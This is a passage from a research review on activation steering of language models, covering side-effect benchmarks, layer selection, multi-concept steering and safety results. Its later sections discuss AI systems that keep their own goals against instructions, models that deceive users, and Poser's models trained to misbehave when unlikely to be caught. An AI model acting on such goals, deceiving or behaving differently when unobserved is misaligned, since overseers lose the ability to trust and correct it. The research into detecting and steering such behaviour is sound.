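These results narrow the gap, but PSR still needs a prompt to imitate. In the personality tests, Heyman and Vandeputte trained it only on answers where the prompt had worked.

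### The side effects of steering

Of the possible side effects, AxBench's score covers only relevance and fluency. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measures many more with a suite called SteerScope. It compares 23 methods, including LoRA, full fine-tuning and two kinds of prompting, on the same two Gemma-2 models as AxBench and with the same kind of concepts. Of its 15 metrics, one measures how clearly the concept appears and eleven measure side effects, including changes in knowledge, mathematics, social bias, truthfulness, wrongful refusals and resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training).

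Yang and colleagues express each of eleven side effects as a share of its metric's full range, then average them. At its best overall setting, A-PSR raised concept expression by 1.20 points out of 2 on the smaller model and 1.30 on the larger one, with average side effects of an 11% and 12% loss, respectively. No activation steering method expressed the concept more strongly than the prompting baseline on either model without also causing greater side effects. Methods that learn their intervention by optimization generally had better trade-offs than those that calculate it quickly, such as difference-in-means.

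Results for 50 concepts on the 9B model show the trade-off. All figures are changes from the unsteered model on a scale of 0 to 2.

| Method | Gain in concept | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency | Gain in AxBench-style score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt written for the concept | 1.08 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 1.03 |
| Fixed one-sentence prompt | 1.45 | 0.51 | −0.03 | 0.98 |
| A-PSR | 1.41 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 1.18 |
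| LoReFT | 1.23 | 0.39 | 0.13 | 0.92 |
| LoRA | 0.82 | 0.19 | 0.11 | 0.69 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.14 | 0.35 |

A-PSR has the highest AxBench-style score, but it makes answers less relevant and less fluent than the tailored prompt does. The fixed prompt, which instructs the model to bring in the concept even if the answer makes no sense, reduces relevance more than A-PSR does. So prompts also have side effects, which can be large when the prompt is forceful.

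A-PSR produces more of the concept than the tailored prompt but does more damage, so the finding does not show that prompting is better overall. An engineer who needs the stronger effect might reasonably accept the extra damage. She can also adjust the strength of steering, whereas a prompt has no such setting.

Since weighting all eleven side effects equally is somewhat arbitrary, Yang and colleagues also tried a million random weightings. In more than 99.8% of them, no other method both expressed the concept more strongly and had milder side effects than the tailored prompt. When the weightings were concentrated on a few side effects, this was true of 89% of them on the smaller model and 92% on the larger one. Someone who cares about only one or two side effects could therefore reach a different conclusion.

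SteerScope also partly supports the survey's suggestion that steering needs less data than fine-tuning. With 24 training examples per concept, A-PSR and LoReFT improved the AxBench-style score more than LoRA did on both models. Difference-in-means did better than LoRA on the 9B model (0.21 against 0.09) but much worse on the 2B model (0.03 against 0.39). The tailored prompt did better than all the steering methods and needed no training examples.

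Yang and colleagues then tested the English-trained methods on requests in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. Most methods still expressed the concept about as strongly, but the damage to the responses grew. On the 2B model, 11 of the 13 methods with a sizeable effect in English reduced relevance more in the other languages, and 9 reduced fluency more. The tailored prompt kept all of its overall gain in those languages, while A-PSR kept 92% and difference-in-means kept 46%. On the 9B model, the tailored prompt kept 95% and A-PSR kept 96%. These tests changed only the language, so they provide little evidence about other unfamiliar inputs.

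The study has other limits. Yang and colleagues trained and tested full fine-tuning on only 20 concepts. They applied all single-layer methods at layer 20, although difference-in-means and ReFT-r1 had done better at layer 10 of the 2B model in AxBench. The scores for concept, relevance and fluency come from AxBench's language-model judge. Its ratings correlated modestly with those of five human raters (0.58), but the raters agreed with one another no better (0.57).

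The Gemma-2 models in AxBench date from 2024 and are small by current standards. Prompting improved more than most steering methods from the 2B to the 9B model, and A-PSR's lead over prompting shrank from 0.14 to 0.045. If that pattern continued, prompting would be even harder to beat on larger models, but two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

SteerScope also uses AxBench's narrow concepts, so it does not test steering towards broad traits such as honesty. Heyman and Vandeputte's personality tests come closer to doing so. The best steering method in those tests did slightly better than prompting on two models and much better on the third.

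## Weaknesses, safety uses and the research agenda

The average scores in these comparisons hide large differences between concepts and between inputs. Wehner and colleagues call steering methods "generally unreliable". A small change in the layer or steering strength can spoil a result, and steering fails altogether for some concepts. Even a vector that works on average shifts the model's output in the wrong direction on some inputs.

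### Why some concepts resist steering

Braun looked for the cause in the activations that researchers use to build a steering vector. He applied contrastive activation addition to Llama-2-7B-Chat, using 36 sets of two-choice questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality. Earlier researchers had steered the model on some of these sets but failed on others.

Two measurements predicted success. One is how closely the differences between paired activations line up with the steering vector. In the toy data, pairing (3,1) with (1,1) and (5,3) with (1,3) gives an average cosine similarity of 1. Swapping the partners lowers the average to 0.80 but leaves the steering vector at (3,0), so this measurement partly depends on how the researcher pairs the texts.

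The other measurement does not. The discriminability index, d′, is the distance between the two groups' averages along the steering direction, divided by their typical spread:

d′ = |mean₊ − mean₋| / √(½(var₊ + var₋))

Along the first axis, the honest activations are at 3 and 5 and the dishonest ones are both at 1. The averages are 3 apart and the variances are 1 and 0, so d′ is about 4.2. If the groups overlapped more, d′ would be lower and steering would probably work less well.

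Braun also built vectors from seven prompt formats. They pointed in different directions but performed about equally well, and they tended to succeed and fail on the same behaviours. This suggests that success depends more on the behaviour than on the wording of the prompts. Braun concludes that a single direction is too simple to capture many behaviours. That may be right, but a low d′ does not prove it, because two groups can overlap along the difference-in-means direction and still separate cleanly along another direction that the method missed.

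Wehner and colleagues recommend paying more attention to the data behind a vector. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (Ye, Ran and colleagues, 2026) supports this. Ye and colleagues kept the intervention the same and changed only where the activations came from, across three models and four kinds of target, such as mentioning a topic or adopting a style. Vectors built from the last token of a prompt that requested the behaviour, before the model had written anything, steered successfully 48% of the time. Vectors built from activations averaged over answers that displayed the behaviour, without the prompt, succeeded 20% of the time. Ye and colleagues infer that the best vectors come from the moment just before a model acts. Braun, whose formats also included activations from before and after the answer, found no such gap but tested only multiple-choice questions.

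A steering vector acts on every token, which may make it unsuited to some traits. Rhyme, for example, matters mainly at the ends of lines. Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026), in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, derived vectors for 36 writing traits in two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. Formal tone, bullet points and rhetorical questions were among the easiest traits to steer in both models. Rhyme, screenplay format and third-person perspective were among the hardest.

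### Finding the right settings

Hundia, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Sweep Less, Steer More*, used d′ to shorten the trial-and-error search for a good layer and strength. A full search over 22 layers and five strengths takes 110 steered runs for each behaviour. They instead calculated d′ for every layer, which needs no extra runs of the model, and tried the five strengths only at the layers with the highest values.

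On multiple-choice questions, the single best-ranked layer achieved a median of 83% of the improvement found by the full search, and the best three achieved 97% with 15 runs. The three-layer shortcut did almost as well on open-ended answers, with medians between 90% and 100%. It was least reliable for hallucination. On Llama-3.1-8B, it raised the multiple-choice score from 0.36 to 0.66, while the full search reached 0.80.

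Hundia and colleagues also tried to predict whether steering would succeed on a particular input. Their predictions worked on multiple-choice questions when d′ was high, but were inconsistent for open-ended answers. An engineer can therefore find good settings with less effort, but still can't reliably tell which answers will go wrong.

A different approach is to let the strength vary with the input. Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models*, change an activation a to

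a + (c·[a, 1])o

Here [a, 1] is the activation with a 1 appended, and c is a learned vector that sets the strength. The formula resembles Heyman and Vandeputte's, except that the strength can be negative. The direction o comes from a probe and stays fixed, so training only learns c. Ten example answers per task were enough.

Across 11 tasks, this method scored higher on average than fixed-strength steering on all four models tested, with each of the three techniques used to find the steering direction. Another adaptive method did no better than a fixed strength, so adaptation alone does not explain the gain. Each task had only 50 test prompts, and the averages do not show how many inputs still shifted in the wrong direction.

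### Unfamiliar tasks and longer texts

Wehner and colleagues report that steering also becomes less effective when conditions change, such as when the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) differs from the one used to derive the vector. They suspect that vectors pick up concepts that just happened to appear alongside the target in the training texts, but acknowledge that this explanation needs evidence. They recommend better data and routine testing on unfamiliar inputs.

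Subbiah and colleagues ran such a test using persona vectors, a method Anthropic developed. A strong language model writes instructions that encourage or discourage a trait, the target model answers questions under both kinds of instruction, and difference-in-means gives the vector. Subbiah and colleagues derived and tuned their vectors on short questions, such as how to improve at public speaking, then used them for summaries and emails.

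Many traits became weaker, especially in summaries. Second-person narration and headers transferred poorly in both models, while tweet style became stronger. Part of the change may come from the scoring, because a different language model judged the summaries and emails and used a different scale. Still, a vector tuned on one task needs retesting before it is used on another.

The survey found little evidence about steering long outputs, and some early signs that vectors derived from short answers do it badly. *Beyond Multiple Choice* (Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian, 2025) has since tested steering on the topic, sentiment, toxicity and readability of summaries. Steering worked, but high strengths made the model repeat itself and invent facts. Prompting preserved quality but gave weaker control, and combining it with moderate steering gave the best balance. This fills part of the gap, though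 a summary is much shorter than a long conversation.

### Steering several concepts at once

A developer may want a model to be honest, polite and concise at once. According to the survey, adding more vectors usually weakens each vector's effect and further damages the model's abilities. The suspected cause is the overlap between features, known as superposition. If one feature lies along (1,0) and another along (1,1), adding (3,0) strengthens both.

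Researchers have proposed making the vectors orthogonal (at right angles to one another) or applying them at different layers. *Extending Activation Steering to Broad Skills and Multiple Behaviours* (2024) reports that merging several vectors into one largely failed, while adding them at different places looked promising. Subbiah and colleagues tested both remedies, along with two kinds of averaging, on up to four traits. With every method, trait expression fell significantly as they added vectors.

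The toy example suggests why orthogonality may not help. Making (1,1) orthogonal to (1,0) leaves (0,1), which no longer overlaps with the first feature but may represent something else.

### Steering as evidence about representations

Wehner and colleagues list "causally verifiable interpretability" among the advantages of steering. If adding a supposed honesty vector makes a model more honest, the vector must affect honesty. As they explain later in the survey, this does not show that the vector is how the model represents honesty.

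Many different vectors can have the same effect. One experiment cited in the survey found 800 orthogonal vectors that made a small model write code. The researcher started with one such vector and searched for others that reproduced its effect at a later layer. For example, if later layers produced code whenever the sum of two entries was high, (3,0) and (0,3) would both work even though they are orthogonal. The additional vectors had to be much longer than the original to have this effect, so some may work through quirks of the network that normal text never triggers.

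A successful edit also does not show that the concept is stored where the edit was made. Wehner and colleagues cite a study in which the best possible edits at randomly chosen places worked about as well as edits at the place where researchers believed the concept was stored. A failed edit is inconclusive too, because the search may have missed a direction that exists.

More recently, Hsu and colleagues found that they could steer a model on several tasks using a random direction at each layer if the steering strength was learned, although directions from probes generally worked better. Directions learned by fine-tuning methods also steered well, but they were only slightly better than random directions at detecting the concept in text. There is stronger evidence that a direction represents a concept if it both detects and controls that concept, and if random directions with the same training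 do not.

### The safety record

By the survey's count, researchers succeeded in steering truthfulness in 17 of 18 experiments and harmfulness in 17 of 17. An experiment counted as a success if steering significantly improved on the unsteered model. That is a fairly low bar, and unpublished failures may also inflate the success rates. For truthfulness, steering often beat fine-tuning but sometimes lost to prompting.

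Results for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, are mixed. Three papers in the survey report controlling it, and two others failed to reproduce the effect. Results also varied by model in later tests by Hundia and colleagues. Steering towards sycophancy at the layers they selected raised the multiple-choice score from 0.54 to 0.78 on Gemma-2-9B and from 0.62 to 0.74 on Qwen3.5-9B, but lowered it from 0.86 to 0.82 on Llama-3.1-8B. They did not test steering away from sycophancy, which is what a developer would want to do.

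Steering can also weaken a model's safeguards. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) reports that the meaning of the target behaviour does not reliably predict when this will happen.

In *SteeringSafety*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) measured such side effects with 18 datasets, covering areas including bias, hallucination, sycophancy, morality and reasoning. They applied five steering methods to three models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. Their effectiveness score is the share of the possible improvement that steering achieves, so raising accuracy from 80% to 90% scores 50%.

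They call the side effects entanglement and calculate it by squaring the change on every other dataset, averaging the squares and taking the square root. A gain of 10 points and a loss of 10 points therefore give an entanglement of 10 rather than cancelling out. The score measures unintended change, which is not always harmful.

Steering against bias achieved less than 20% of the possible improvement, perhaps because the models already scored well. Steering against hallucination worked in some models and not in others. It also changed how often models agreed with political opinions, by up to 28 percentage points towards the left in one case and 25 towards the right in another. Social behaviours such as sycophancy were the most vulnerable overall, while reasoning scores barely changed.

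Siu and colleagues also tried steering only when a prompt resembled the intended kind of input. This usually reduced side effects without making steering less effective, but did not eliminate them. Even with this safeguard, steering Llama-3.1-8B to stop contradicting the text it had been given made the model more biased and worse on moral questions, and it refused fewer harmful requests. For bias, the rule triggered too often because the test prompts looked too much like ordinary ones. Siu and colleagues hypothesize that superposition is a cause.

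### Goals and deception

Wehner and colleagues think steering could be especially useful for models that would ignore instructions. An AI system that values a goal for its own sake has a reason to keep it, because adopting another would make the original less likely to be achieved, so it might disregard a prompt asking it to change. A model trying to deceive its users might likewise disregard an instruction to be truthful. Steering directly changes the activations from which the model computes its answer, so it does not depend on the model following instructions. As a small precedent, researchers found a vector that changed the goal of a maze-solving network.

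The survey also raises a strong objection to deriving steering vectors from prompts. When a prompt tells a model to be honest, as in the survey's worked example, a cooperative model may represent its own intention to be honest, while a deceptive one may represent "The human wants me to be honest". Adding a vector derived from the deceptive model's activations would strengthen its belief about what people want, which might even help it deceive them.

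The objection defeats the simplest version of the argument, because finding a vector by this method requires the model's cooperation, even though applying one does not. Ye and colleagues got their best vectors from models that were about to do as the prompt asked, which makes the problem worse because a deceptive model would not be about to comply.

Other ways of finding the vector also have problems. A researcher could compare true and false statements without instructing the model, but a model can represent a statement as true and still output that it is false. She could train a vector to produce honest answers, but she would need to know which answers were honest, and she can't check that in the cases where deception matters most.

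The survey cites an attempt at steering deception that shows how misleading an apparent success can be. In *Poser*, Clymer, Juang and Field (2024) fine-tuned 36 copies of LLaMA-13B to choose actions in role-play scenarios. Half always chose the harmless action, and the other half misbehaved when they were unlikely to be caught. The task was to pick out the misbehaving model in each of 324 pairs, using only prompts on which both models gave the same answer.

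Clymer and colleagues contrasted scenarios with weaker and stronger oversight to find a direction for "it is safe to misbehave", then added it to the activations. In every pair of models, the misbehaving model shifted more towards misbehaviour. But subtracting the direction identified the misbehaving models equally well, and adding random noise identified 98% of them. The direction had probably disrupted the models without changing any belief about safety.

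The noise uncovered the misbehaving models and only the steering failed, but Wehner and colleagues describe the result as a failure to both uncover and steer deception. Directions for suspicious concepts such as security also identified 71% of the misbehaving models without steering, compared with 50% for guessing. However, these models had learned to play a part and answer with a single letter, so the result may not apply to a model that became deceptive on its own.

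### Progress on the research agenda

Wehner and colleagues called for a benchmark covering many kinds of concept, several models and the known weaknesses of steering. Progress has been clearest in this area. Siu and colleagues based SteeringSafety's modular design partly on the survey's framework, and SteerScope measures many other side effects, though both mostly test small models.

Wehner and colleagues also wanted methods that go beyond a fixed direction, including representations that change with context or during an answer. Hsu and colleagues' method is a partial step, because it varies the strength but keeps the direction at each layer the same. Within one structured answer, it made one field more positive and another more negative while leaving a third unchanged, which a fixed strength could not do.

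Theory has advanced less. Wehner and colleagues describe the field as almost entirely experimental and suggest borrowing tools from causal inference, for example to separate a vector's direct effects from its indirect ones. Braun's measurements help predict success, but they are correlations and do not explain why a behaviour has its particular geometry.

Evidence on larger models is still limited. Hsu and colleagues included Llama-3.1-70B, which is much bigger than most models in the survey. Siu and colleagues found that the best methods stayed largely the same across Qwen models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, a narrow range of sizes. Outsiders cannot steer a commercial model without access to its activations, so evidence on those models must come mainly from the companies. Anthropic's system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models, describe using steering to reduce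 Claude's awareness of being evaluated and check whether its behavior changes.

The proposal to steer agents' goals remains the least tested. Hundia and colleagues raised Qwen3.5-9B's score for corrigibility, or willingness to accept correction, from 0.32 to 0.84 on multiple-choice questions. But choosing the corrigible answer is much easier than giving up a goal halfway through a long task.
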